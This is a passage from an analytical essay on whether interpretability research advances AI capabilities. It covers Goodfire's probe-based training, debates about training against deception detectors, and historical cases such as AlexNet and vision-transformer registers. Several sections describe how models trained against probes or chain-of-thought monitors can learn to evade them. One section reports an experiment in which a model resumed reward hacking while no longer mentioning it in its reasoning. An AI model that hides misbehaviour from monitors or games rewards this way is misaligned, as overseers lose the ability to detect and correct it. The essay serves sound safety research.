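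This calculation rests on the assumption that developers need to succeed only once. The answer is different if improvements can be combined. When twenty methods each cut the cost of training by 10 per cent and all work together, the twenty-first still cuts the remaining cost by 10 per cent. Many improvements to neural networks do combine, at least in part, so a new one can still add to capabilities when developers already have plenty. How far they combine at the scale of the largest models is an empirical question, and it probably matters more than the number of people in each field. The participant who made the objection did not claim to know the real figures, and also allowed that alignment might be so hard that most interpretability work doesn't help with it.

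As evidence, the original commenter said that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities were far more numerous and better than papers using it for alignment. The commenter knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, a form of steering. Others named a second steering method, inspired by work on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello, and techniques for editing what a model has stored. The disagreement is partly about what should count, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of their effect on either side. One reply said that none of the capability papers had contributed to a state-of-the-art model.

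The commenter wanted to narrow interpretability research to the values inside AI systems and how to influence them, much as Mckernon recommends. They argued that broad exploration turns up whatever is easiest to find, and that most of this will be useful for capabilities. The reply was that narrow research helps with known problems, while broad research may help with problems nobody has noticed. If Bushnaq is right about the single tree, it may not be possible to study values separately, or at least not deeply enough to solve the problem.

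The following month, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) complained more generally that people can describe almost anything as speeding up AI, directly or indirectly, and that the fear of doing so was paralysing alignment research. The asymmetry argument is open to this complaint because it applies to any knowledge that both fields can use. Without some estimate of the size of the effect, the argument would also count against most of the alternatives to interpretability.

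### Later versions of the argument

plex (2024), in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, argues from who benefits. The United States spent 4.4 per cent of its federal budget on the space race at the peak, and landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. plex suspects that interpretability has come to dominate alignment research for a similar reason. Companies that build ever larger models can use it to find places where a model works inefficiently, and to judge whether a change has helped. Researchers should therefore ask who will cite their work, plex advises, and not whether they can think of a good use for it.

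A company's motive is weak evidence of what its research will achieve, since firms pay for plenty of work that leads nowhere. Commenters on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* also offered other explanations for interpretability's popularity, namely that it prepares people for ordinary jobs in machine learning and that AI companies find it easy to evaluate. Looking back, plex mostly stood by the claim that interpretability has strong potential to boost capabilities, but acknowledged that the post left these explanations out.

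Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan had already argued about motives at Anthropic, which one called the largest publisher of interpretability research. One guessed that its interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to help the rest of the company with capabilities, mainly because people want to produce work that excites their colleagues. Another thought the team had nearly full control over its research directions. Neither offered evidence from inside the company. Since then, parts of the field have become more open about wanting better models, as Potts's essay illustrates.

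A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?*, considers how AI systems might use interpretability research. It starts from "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that researchers made fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge by altering its activations, and imagines a model doing this to itself. More seriously, a model might learn something from an experiment or from its users, use interpretability to find which weights to change to retain the lesson, and then change them. The post suggests that the research may favour dangerous systems over safety, because it will need automation to be useful and future models may be better at it than people are.

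The bridge example shows that people can change what a model talks about, but this falls far short of making it more capable. The difficult step is working out which weights to change, and the post gives no evidence that anyone can do it. Mckernon had a similar worry in 2023, after GPT-4 produced explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. He concluded that research that makes models understandable to humans is much safer than research that makes them understandable to AI. If automated researchers become common, the comparison of human workforces will matter less, and more will depend on which side has the better systems and the computers to run them.

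### Soares's closed network

Soares supports interpretability research, which he considers some of the best work that many people can do step by step. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he proposes a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to push the frontier of capabilities. In his statement for Hobbhahn and Chan, he says that with "magic coordination powers" he would close the whole interpretability community to outsiders and keep the promise in force until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He thinks it is much more urgent to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

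This would address the asymmetry by changing who can use a finding. It would also slow interpretability down, as Soares admits, and somebody would have to build it. Bushnaq wrote in 2023 that organisations had little infrastructure for sharing sensitive research. He suggested starting with honour-based confidentiality agreements, so that researchers would not lose time setting up something better when time was shortest. Other commenters on Soares's post wanted lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet.

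Membership is also a problem because many interpretability researchers work for companies that want more capable models, and a promise not to help with that could conflict with their jobs. Casper advises that people who work on risky things should have no stake in the potential profits, which would exclude many of the same researchers. But if the network leaves them out, much of the research will happen outside it.

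Steiner doubts that secrecy would achieve much. He expects hoarded secrets to lose their value quickly, presumably because other people make the same discoveries. Like Nanda, he would mostly avoid research whose results are harmful to share, but he makes an exception for people who learn something surprising in the course of their work. He also expects the incentives for secrecy to grow as organisations get close to building superintelligent AI. Soares's network would be most useful then, because delaying a rival's discovery by a few months could matter, but its members would also have the most to gain by breaking their promise.

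## The view that findings from inside a model should be used in training it

Soares's network would keep findings about trained models away from people who want to make new ones more powerful. In February 2026 Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued for using such findings directly in training. In his essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* he complains that developers work by guess and check. They train a model, test it, adjust the data or the objective and train again, with no way to steer during a run. McGrath compares this to a control system without feedback. He wants interpretability to supply the measurements needed to correct training as it happens, an approach he calls "intentional design".

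### Choosing what a model learns from a text

McGrath's example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training teaches both behaviours or neither, because the gradient contains no information about which of its numbers affect which behaviour.

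Goodfire sorts the gradient with a sparse autoencoder, which has already supplied a dictionary of directions d_i. For each token t in the text, z_{i,t} is the strength with which direction i is active, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, that is, the rate at which the loss would rise as each activation grew. Averaged over the T tokens of the text, the score of a direction is

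s_i = (1/T) Σ_t z_{i,t} (d_i · g_t).

The inner product d_i · g_t is the rate at which the loss changes as the activations move along d_i. A negative score means that more of that direction would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it. Suppose that, at one token, the arithmetic direction has an activation of 2 and an inner product of −0.3, while the pirate direction has 3 and −0.4. Multiplying these gives contributions of −0.6 and −1.2, so by this measure training on the token strengthens the pirate direction more than the arithmetic one. A direction for legal language with an activation of zero contributes nothing.

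Each direction then gets an automatically generated label describing what it stands for. In McGrath's example, the text also strengthened "encouraging and positive language" and a habit of starting sentences with "So", which nobody had meant to teach. With these labels, a person can say "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" and an algorithm can leave out the matching parts of the update. McGrath imagines that, at scale, a language model would make these choices for every piece of training data, guided by a written constitution.

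The obvious way to leave a part out is to project it out of the gradient. If d has length one, the new gradient is

g′ = g − (g · d)d,

which has no component along d. McGrath says this fails. The loss is the same as before, so a model that talks like a pirate still predicts the pirate text better, and many parts of the network can help it to do so. In a March 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode, he explained that if someone removes the direction halfway through the network, training simply uses a component in a later layer. He calls such methods "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient.

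McGrath writes that other algorithms can make the selection work, but does not describe Goodfire's. On the podcast he gave commercial reasons for this, and said the company would not want to have published everything except the last step if the research turned out to be dangerous. Outsiders can therefore check how Goodfire scores directions, but not how it does the harder part, selecting among them. McGrath also admits that developers could deal with the pirates in other ways, such as generating arithmetic texts in plain English. But someone would have to notice the problem beforehand, and he thinks nobody can anticipate every unintended lesson in a large dataset.

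### Altering activations while the model learns

Two published methods that McGrath cites as inspiration change the activations during training rather than the gradient. Both apply to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on narrower data.

Preventative steering starts with a direction v for an unwanted trait, which researchers have found beforehand, and adds it to the activations throughout fine-tuning:

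h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. It seems odd to push a model towards the trait one wants to avoid. But the added vector already supplies the trait, so the weights have less reason to change in order to supply it, and developers can take the vector away afterwards. When ctoth, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, asked why this was not just training on an interpretability tool, another commenter replied that the method adds no penalty based on a probe and only cancels a push that the data would otherwise exert. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says it can prevent certain types of misalignment.

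Concept ablation fine-tuning does the reverse. It removes the unwanted direction, so that the model has to fit the data without it:

h ← h − (h · v)v.

One use is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, becomes malicious in general. Neel Nanda, who worked on the intervention, reports in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that it "seems to somewhat work". He attributes this to gradient descent taking the easiest way to fit the data. When the model can fit the data in a harmless way, the intervention only has to make the harmful way harder than that, but when the model can fit the data only by getting round the intervention, training will probably find a way to do so.

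This explains why projection fails on the pirate text. Every answer in it contains pirate speech, and a model that does not talk like a pirate cannot predict it well. Bad medical advice is different, because a model can learn to give it without becoming malicious on other topics.

### Rewarding a model with a probe's score

Goodfire's first full demonstration changes the reward used in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This method works well for mathematics and code because a program can easily check the answers, but checking a biography takes a person with some expertise or a strong model with a search engine.

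Prasad and colleagues paid for that checking once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, searched the web and judged a large sample of Gemma's claims and attempted corrections, and the researchers fitted probes to Gemma's activations to reproduce its verdicts. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the estimate is high enough, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim and to write out its reply. Two further probes then grade the reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is

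legibility × relevance × probe score,

so a reply that does badly on any of the three earns very little.

The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the trained model's reply. The trained model can therefore affect its score only through the words it writes, and no gradient passes through the probes. It could fool the probes only with wording that misleads the frozen copy, not by shifting its own activations.

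The main result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations. Of every 100 that the original model produced, 10 disappeared because training had changed what the model wrote in the first place, and another 13 because the model fixed or withdrew the false claim. Inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it removed the other 35, by making later mistakes less likely. Most of the reduction therefore requires the probes to keep running while people use the model, and the full reduction also requires picking the best of 32 candidate replies. The original model, with no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent when the researchers gave it the same monitoring and inserted its corrections. The 58 per cent figure therefore considerably overstates the evidence for training on a probe. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6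 before, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to supply the rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, about 90 times the roughly $3,800 that the probes cost.

Scores on standard tests of ability barely changed. The biggest fall was two points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and a few other scores rose by a point or less. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, this experiment had almost no capabilities externality. The method could have a much larger one, because expensive grading limits training on many skills besides factual accuracy. A probe would be a useful, cheaper substitute for any of those skills that it can detect in the activations. Prasad and colleagues hope that such signals will help people design models with "desirable capabilities".

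However, an accurate probe does not guarantee a useful reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a simple probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's output to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

### An auditing tool that also trains

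The probe that detected a sleeper agent only read the model's activations, but a developer could use the same probe, unchanged, in a training reward. Whether work on probes counts as analysis or as training therefore depends on how someone later uses them, which the person who built the probe may not control.

Goodfire intends its methods for capability as well as safety. McGrath expects the same approach, intentional design, to bring both better alignment and more efficient learning. An expert's written comment on an answer contains far more information than a single score, but ordinary training discards most of that information. If interpretability could turn the comment into changes to particular parts of the network, a model would need fewer examples to learn the same thing. McGrath predicts "a dramatically better return to scale", which would clearly be a gain in capabilities.

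He also wants researchers to judge interpretability tools by whether they make training produce the desired results. That would give the field a measure of progress, which it has lacked. It would also mean that analysis could no longer be presumed safe on the grounds that analysts aren't trying to improve training.

McGrath says that Goodfire does not want to create superintelligence through AI systems that improve themselves. He says its main aim is to extract scientific knowledge from models of particular fields, such as protein folding, and that it works on alignment because other companies seem to be racing towards superintelligence. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in people accepting the technique. According to The Cognitive Revolution, it had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and Balsam said its contracts start in the seven figures. By the summer of 2026,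 the page for Goodfire's blog post *Features as Rewards* also advertised a product called Silico, "the platform for intentional model design".

A commenter on Nanda's post could not see how Goodfire's investors expected to profit unless the company helped the leading AI companies train their models. Nanda doubted that this was the plan, arguing that only about five such customers exist and that they would rather rediscover a method than pay a high price for it. In another discussion, he described training with interpretability as one of several directions that Goodfire cares about. Balsam says that Goodfire's customers either have their own models or want to adapt open ones. Whoever the customers are, McGrath has a stake in the view that the risks are manageable, and the hallucination paper, which describes its method in detail, is better evidence than his essay.

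### What happens to a test when training optimises against it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed using interpretability as a "test set" for AI systems. Developers would train a model by other means and then look inside it for signs of deception or other faults. Passing this test is evidence that the model lacks such faults only if the model was never trained to pass it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, objected in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the same objection in 2025 and called the practice "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model produced it or on the tool that reveals this, because people need the tool to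 find out when the model is misbehaving. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes both writers in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers and a probe flags 90 of them. Developers then penalise flagged answers until the probe flags none. The model may have become honest, or it may now deceive people only in the ways that the probe missed in the other ten answers. If the model had never been trained against the probe, the absence of flags would have been good evidence of honesty, but here training selected for that result whether or not the model became honest.

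Something like this has happened with chain of thought, the reasoning some models write out before they answer. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, described an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning contained a plan for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The model reward hacked less at first, but with more training the behaviour came back and the written reasoning no longer mentioned it.

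This objection would keep probes out of training to protect the test, and someone could hold it while believing that interpretability will never make models more powerful. It therefore supports a different line from the one between analysing models and training them. Mowshowitz's rule forbids a probe in the reward, even when the only purpose is to make a model honest. It allows a new optimiser or a filter on the data, which may be risky for other reasons but does not train against the probe.

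### Keeping some tools back

McGrath accepts that there is a tension here and suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The training tools have to run on every piece of data, so Goodfire would need ones that use little compute, and he proposes sparse autoencoders among others. A test before release happens once, so it can take more time and compute. He would reserve AI agents that investigate a model at length for this test, along with "activation oracles", which he expects to be harder to evade because they are more flexible than a dictionary of directions.

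This would protect the test only if a model that evades the tools used in training does not also evade the others. McGrath notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and that training that makes the assumption false could make them all fail at once. He calls every solution so far hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses one on a leading company's most advanced model. On the podcast he said that people should not yet use intentional design on such models, and that he would first want to see auditors find hidden faults as well when it has been used as when it has not. Balsam would not recommend using it to make a model less deceptive, and thought there might be purposes for which nobody should ever use it.

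Goodfire's other defence is that the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model and its output is used only as a reward. McGrath agrees that running the gradient through a probe on the model in training fails at once, since the gradient shows exactly how to change the activations so that the probe misses them. A reward indicates only how good the reply was. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that this difference should matter because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that already occurs. Suppose a model attempts a task 32 times and cheats in 16 of them. If a probe flags 95 per cent of the cheats (the figure is invented) and no honest attempts, then on average 0.8 cheats and all 16 honest attempts escape the penalty, so about 95 per cent of the attempts that training reinforces are honest.

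The calculation leaves out why models cheat. If an honest attempt succeeds half the time and a cheat always succeeds, an unflagged cheat receives twice the average reward of an honest attempt. Unflagged cheats will then become more common during training, even though they start out rare. Factual accuracy may be an easier case than cheating, because in Goodfire's experiment a false correction that the probe missed received no extra reward. The post also concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe.

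Whether probes stay accurate after such training seems to depend on the set-up. Prasad and colleagues found that their grading probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original, though they checked this in only one training run. McGrath says that when the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe. He and Balsam also cite work by the safety research organisation FAR AI, which found that some set-ups do teach models to evade a probe. The result depended partly on the probe's quality and on whether gradients could pass through it.

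### The conditions that Nanda and Byrnes attach

Nanda defends research on these methods but does not claim that companies should use them on their most advanced models. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what people want. Most developers accept doing this to a model's behaviour but think it is bad to do it to the chain of thought, and he sees no fundamental reason why the activations must be off limits. Some faults may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as behaving well only because it knows that somebody is watching.

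Nanda worries more about refitting the probe every hundred steps than about leaving it fixed. If a model shifts its activations away from a fixed probe, researchers can probably fit a new one afterwards and find the same information elsewhere. With refitting, such a shift evades the probe only until the next refit, so training puts pressure on "the property of being probeable". Nanda admits that refitting would probably also make the technique more effective, so developers will be tempted to do it.

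He also thinks the purpose matters. Using a model's internals to teach it a better coding style seems fairly harmless to him, because it is unlikely to damage anyone's ability to detect deception. Using them to make the model safe could damage that ability. This reverses the usual ranking, which treats safety work as safer than capabilities work. Training with a probe to improve coding is riskier than training with one to discourage deception if the main danger is that models become more powerful too soon, but less risky if the main danger is that auditors lose their tools. A developer who wanted to avoid both dangers could use a model's internals in training for very few purposes.

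Nanda also questions how much there is to protect. He does not know of a lie detector he trusts, and he regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's published safety reports as experimental. One commenter replied that developers who train against a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and those who train against its reasoning can still check its activations, but those who train against its activations have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that activations can be checked in many ways, and that more flexible probes may still work if simple ones break. The commenter also expected companies to assume a useful technique was harmless until somebody proved otherwise. Nanda thought that any real harm would be easy to prove, and that he would probably ask a junior researcher to run the experiment.

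Byrnes completely agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward version of this training in language models, but he sees an exception in the human brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must be using information from learned beliefs. Yet this does not simply teach people to believe that their friends are fine. Byrnes thinks this is because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. The reward changes what a person wants, while events in the world keep updating the beliefs that the reward system uses.

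A language model has no such division, since a reward can change any of its weights. Goodfire's frozen copy provides a similar separation during training, because the reward cannot alter the activations that the probe reads. But the reward does alter the trained model, which is the one people will use. In reply to Byrnes, a commenter suggested applying the reward only to the parameters responsible for desires, but admitted that nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters. Byrnes does not think the separation is enough. About a week after publishing, he added that if a system happened to deceive without being detected, the reward would still reinforce the deception.

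*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, another forum post, proposes that developers train on a model's internals only as the very last step, and run every safety evaluation on the version from before that step. The training could not then distort the evaluation results. However, the evaluated model would differ from the one most people use, which is presumably why the post also calls for companies to make the earlier version available.

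### How soon a company could do this

Much of Nanda's case for going ahead with the research rests on his forecast that leading companies are very unlikely to start using model internals in training soon. He thinks adding them to the training software would be "a massive pain", so companies would do it only for a large gain. If he is right, researchers have time to find out which methods are dangerous before anybody relies on them.

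Several people replying to Nanda disagreed. One asked why a company couldn't run a probe on the activations after each answer and add the result to the reward. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". Another commenter estimated that the change would take them a few days at most, with little risk of breaking anything else, and did not think regular refitting would be very hard either. The same exchange also covered reward models, which companies have long used to predict human ratings. These are often language models with a simple linear readout on the last layer, which is almost the same thing as a probe, so companies may already have most of the necessary software. The comparison is also mildly reassuring, since reward models have not obviously ruined interpretability.

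If the commenters are right, probes are an exception to the idea that it takes many steps to get from explaining a network to building a better one. Prasad and colleagues have published both the change to training and a demonstration of it on a model with 12 billion parameters. A team that wants to reduce hallucinations therefore only has to make the change work in a larger model, as it would with a published optimiser.

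## Whether flaws found in trained networks have led to better designs

Training a model on a probe's score is a recent idea, but people have used what they saw inside trained networks to design better ones since at least 2013. Three well-known examples involve AlexNet (an early image classifier), image models built from transformers, and the attention heads of language models. People remember these cases because the new designs worked, so they aren't evidence of how often analysis leads to a better design, but they do show how it happens and roughly how much the analysis contributed.

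It is easy to overstate how much analysing trained networks has contributed to better designs. Researchers can test a design change with an ablation study, in which they train models that differ only in that change and compare the results. But the results would be the same whether the idea came from studying an earlier model or from a lucky guess, so an ablation cannot show that the analysis was needed. Often the only evidence is the designers' own account of where they got the idea.

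### What Zeiler and Fergus saw in AlexNet

AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand classes. Its five best guesses missed the right class for 16.4 per cent of the pictures, against about 26 per cent for the runner-up. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. AlexNet's first filters were 11 by 11 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

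The first filters apply directly to pixels, so anyone can display them as small pictures. Later layers work on the output of earlier ones and are much harder to interpret. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) interpreted them by running the network backwards from a single activation. They set every other activation in the layer to zero, then undid each layer's operations back to the pixels. One of these operations keeps only the largest value in each small region and loses its position, so they recorded the positions when running the network forwards and reused them when running it backwards. The resulting picture shows which part of the photograph produced the activation. For example, the pictures showed that one feature responded to grass in the background, although the photographs that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common.

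The method involves no learning and does not change the network. When Zeiler and Fergus applied it to AlexNet's design, they found that the first filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. They also found aliasing in the second layer. Aliasing is the false patterns that appear when samples are taken too far apart, as when a camera photographs a finely striped shirt. They attributed the aliasing to the stride of 4.

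So Zeiler and Fergus cut the first filters to 7 by 7 pixels, reduced the stride to 2 and trained a new network. Its error on ImageNet's validation pictures, again allowing five guesses per picture, was 16.5 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for their own copy of AlexNet. Six of their networks combined had an error of 14.8 per cent on the test pictures, the best published result until the 2013 contest.

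The 1.6-point improvement came from the whole redesign, which included more than the two repairs. AlexNet's designers had split it across two graphics cards, leaving out many connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers, and Zeiler and Fergus restored them. They also noticed during training that a few of the first-layer filters dominated the rest, and shrank any filter whose weights grew too large. They do not report how much the smaller filters and stride helped on their own. The paper is therefore good evidence that their network was better than AlexNet, but weaker evidence that fixing the faults they saw was the reason.

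*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, adds that such visualisations are subjective because researchers usually interpret them by eye. Zeiler and Fergus saw the aliasing in some pictures and no longer saw it in those from the new network, but they did not measure it.

A team without visualisations could perhaps have found the same design by trial and error. Training took about 12 days on one graphics card, so trying every combination of four filter sizes and three strides would have taken 144 days on one card, or 12 days on twelve cards. A well-equipped laboratory could have done this. But the team would first have had to suspect the filter size and stride of the first layer, when AlexNet had eight layers and many other settings to try. Zeiler and Fergus identified those two settings by looking inside the network.

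They also tested less directed changes, training six versions of the two networks with wider or narrower later layers. Only one had a lower error than the network it came from. Widening the middle layers of the new design cut the error from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent, about a third as much as the main redesign, although no visualisation had suggested it. They do not say how many filter sizes they tried before settling on 7 by 7, so nobody can compare the success rates of the two approaches.

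*A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) says that people designed such networks mainly by "hit-and-trial" before 2013, and that the visualisations led to the changes Zeiler and Fergus made. Barez and colleagues count Zeiler and Fergus's work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, so it is hard for a defender of the proposed line to argue that it was some other kind of research.

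Zeiler and Fergus's paper is a clear case of analysis leading to a more capable model. Several steps usually separate explaining a model from improving one, but they gave no protection here because the same two people took all of them in one paper. However, Zeiler and Fergus wanted better models from the start, and complained that progress depends on trial and error without an understanding of how models work, so their success does not count against the argument that people who aren't trying to improve training seldom do.

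### Spare tokens in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, the class token, summarises the whole image. Researchers can map how strongly the class token attends to each patch, and in a model called DINO these maps outlined objects neatly. A method called LOST used DINO's internal representations to locate objects without labelled examples. DINO's successor, DINOv2, did well on other tasks that depend on fine detail, but LOST worked surprisingly badly with it.

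In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2 per cent of DINOv2's patch tokens had activations with roughly ten times the usual norm, a measure of the overall size of a list of numbers. Most of these tokens came from areas such as plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. The high-norm tokens appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training run.

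Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what these high-norm tokens contained. A probe could recover a patch's position from an ordinary token 42 per cent of the time, but from a high-norm token only 23 per cent. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But a probe identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single token was right 79 per cent of the time with a high-norm token and 17 per cent with an ordinary one. The high-norm tokens had apparently lost details of their own patches and held information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that a large model learns which patches carry little information and reuses their tokens as storage.

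If this was right, a model that could store information elsewhere would not need to overwrite any patches. Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and that the model discards at the end. They then trained three kinds of model with and without registers.

| Model | Objects located by LOST, % (without → with) | Segmentation score (without → with) | ImageNet accuracy, % (without → with) |
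|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 84.3 → 84.8 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 78.2 → 78.1 |

The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three models. Segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to an object or a background, improved slightly. Object discovery improved a great deal in two of the models, although DINOv2 still did not match the original DINO's 61.9 per cent. OpenCLIP was the exception, which fits the diagnosis fairly well, because the internal numbers LOST uses for that model were already free of outliers. Four registers added less than 2 per cent to the computation.

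These comparisons are much cleaner than the one with AlexNet, and they leave little doubt that registers help DINOv2. The evidence that researchers needed the analysis to come up with registers is weaker. Darcet and colleagues point out that Burtsev and colleagues had proposed the same mechanism in 2020 in *Memory Transformer*, where they improved a language model's translations by adding spare tokens. Burtsev's group did this without knowing about the high-norm tokens in image models.

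The analysis gave a reason to try training large image models with spare tokens, called registers, and predicted which tasks would benefit. An engineer who added registers on a hunch and checked only ImageNet accuracy would have seen a gain of half a point in one model and nothing useful in the others, and might well have dropped the idea. If she had known that the model was overwriting patches, she would have tested registers on tasks that depend on individual patches, where they made a large difference.

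Registers also made the attention maps smoother and easier to read. Earlier in 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no change meant to make a network more understandable that had also improved its performance. Registers come close, since Darcet and colleagues set out to improve both readability and performance. The result is also a counterexample to Payor's argument that capabilities research uses up any understanding people gain, because the redesigned model was easier to read than the old one. The improvement in readability is modest, however, because seeing clearly where a model attends still leaves most of its computation unexplained.

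### Getting the benefit of registers without retraining

Two years later, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high-norm tokens to their source. In one OpenCLIP model, the tokens appeared immediately after the sixth layer's MLP, and fewer than ten neurons there seemed to produce them. Jiang and colleagues could move the tokens around the image, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart, by copying each neuron's highest activation to chosen patches and setting its activation to zero everywhere else.

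They then appended one extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the outliers into it. This required no training or changes to the weights. DINOv2's segmentation score rose from 48.2 to 49.1, matching a version trained with registers. Its error in estimating depth fell from 0.387 to 0.378, slightly below the 0.382 of the version trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3 per cent, whereas training with registers had raised it to 86.7. On object discovery, Jiang and colleagues report an improvement of about 20 points over models without registers.

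The extra token is needed because the model relies on the high-norm tokens, so deleting them as a defect would have made it much worse. When Jiang and colleagues simply switched the neurons off, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20 per cent.

This experiment is a problem for a rule that classifies research by whether it changes a training run. The rule would class the work with trained registers as risky and Jiang and colleagues' work as post-hoc analysis, yet the resulting models perform almost equally well. The fix that needs no training may spread more easily, since anyone who has downloaded a model can apply it, while only a few organisations can afford to retrain it. Better image segmentation is not dangerous, but the same reasoning would apply to a fix that made a language model better at planning.

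Jiang and colleagues probably could not have found this fix without looking inside the model. Adding a blank token to a finished network is easy to try, but people don't find the right handful of neurons and copy their activations by accident. The fix differs in this respect from registers, which other researchers had already invented for translation. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which features of training produced the outliers, and researchers were still comparing models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026).

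### Why an attention head cannot ignore everything

Language models have a similar habit of using unimportant tokens for something else, and in their case the arithmetic of attention explains much of it. For every token in a text, an attention head gives a score x_j to each token that it can see. It turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax,

a_j = e^(x_j) / Σ_k e^(x_k),

and its output is an average of information from those tokens, using these weights. The denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the weights always add up to 1.

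Suppose the head can attend to four tokens and none of them is relevant, so each has a score of 0. Since e⁰ is 1, each token gets a weight of 1/4. If all four scores were −10, the weights would still be 1/4, because only the differences between scores matter. The weights always add up to 1, so the head has to pass on irrelevant information.

It could pass on much less if the denominator contained an extra term that belonged to no token. With an extra e³, which is about 20.1, each of the four tokens gets

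1 / (4 + 20.1) ≈ 0.04,

and together they get about 0.17. The other 0.83 goes nowhere. If a relevant token with a score of 6 then replaces one of the four, its numerator is e⁶, about 403, and its weight is 403 / (403 + 3 + 20.1), or about 0.95. The extra term quiets the head when nothing matters and barely affects it when something does.

Standard softmax has no such term, but a model can learn a substitute. The head can give one unimportant token, called an attention sink, a high score so that it absorbs most of the weight. This does little harm as long as the token adds little to the output. The first token of a text is well suited to this role because every later position can attend to it.

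### From StreamingLLM to gpt-oss

Xiao, Tian and colleagues came across the effect while trying to make chatbots run for a very long time (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). A language model stores some numbers for every earlier token, so it uses more memory as the conversation grows. An easy way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens, but the model breaks down as soon as the conversation's first few tokens are gone.

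Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. When Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept the first 4 and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but which tokens they were made little difference. Attention maps of a smaller Llama-2 model showed that heads in all but the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token.

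The remedy, called StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens in the store permanently and requires no training. With it, several families of models remained stable over 4 million tokens, and it ran up to 22 times faster than the only other workable method. It does not lengthen a model's memory, though, because anything that drops out of the store is still lost.

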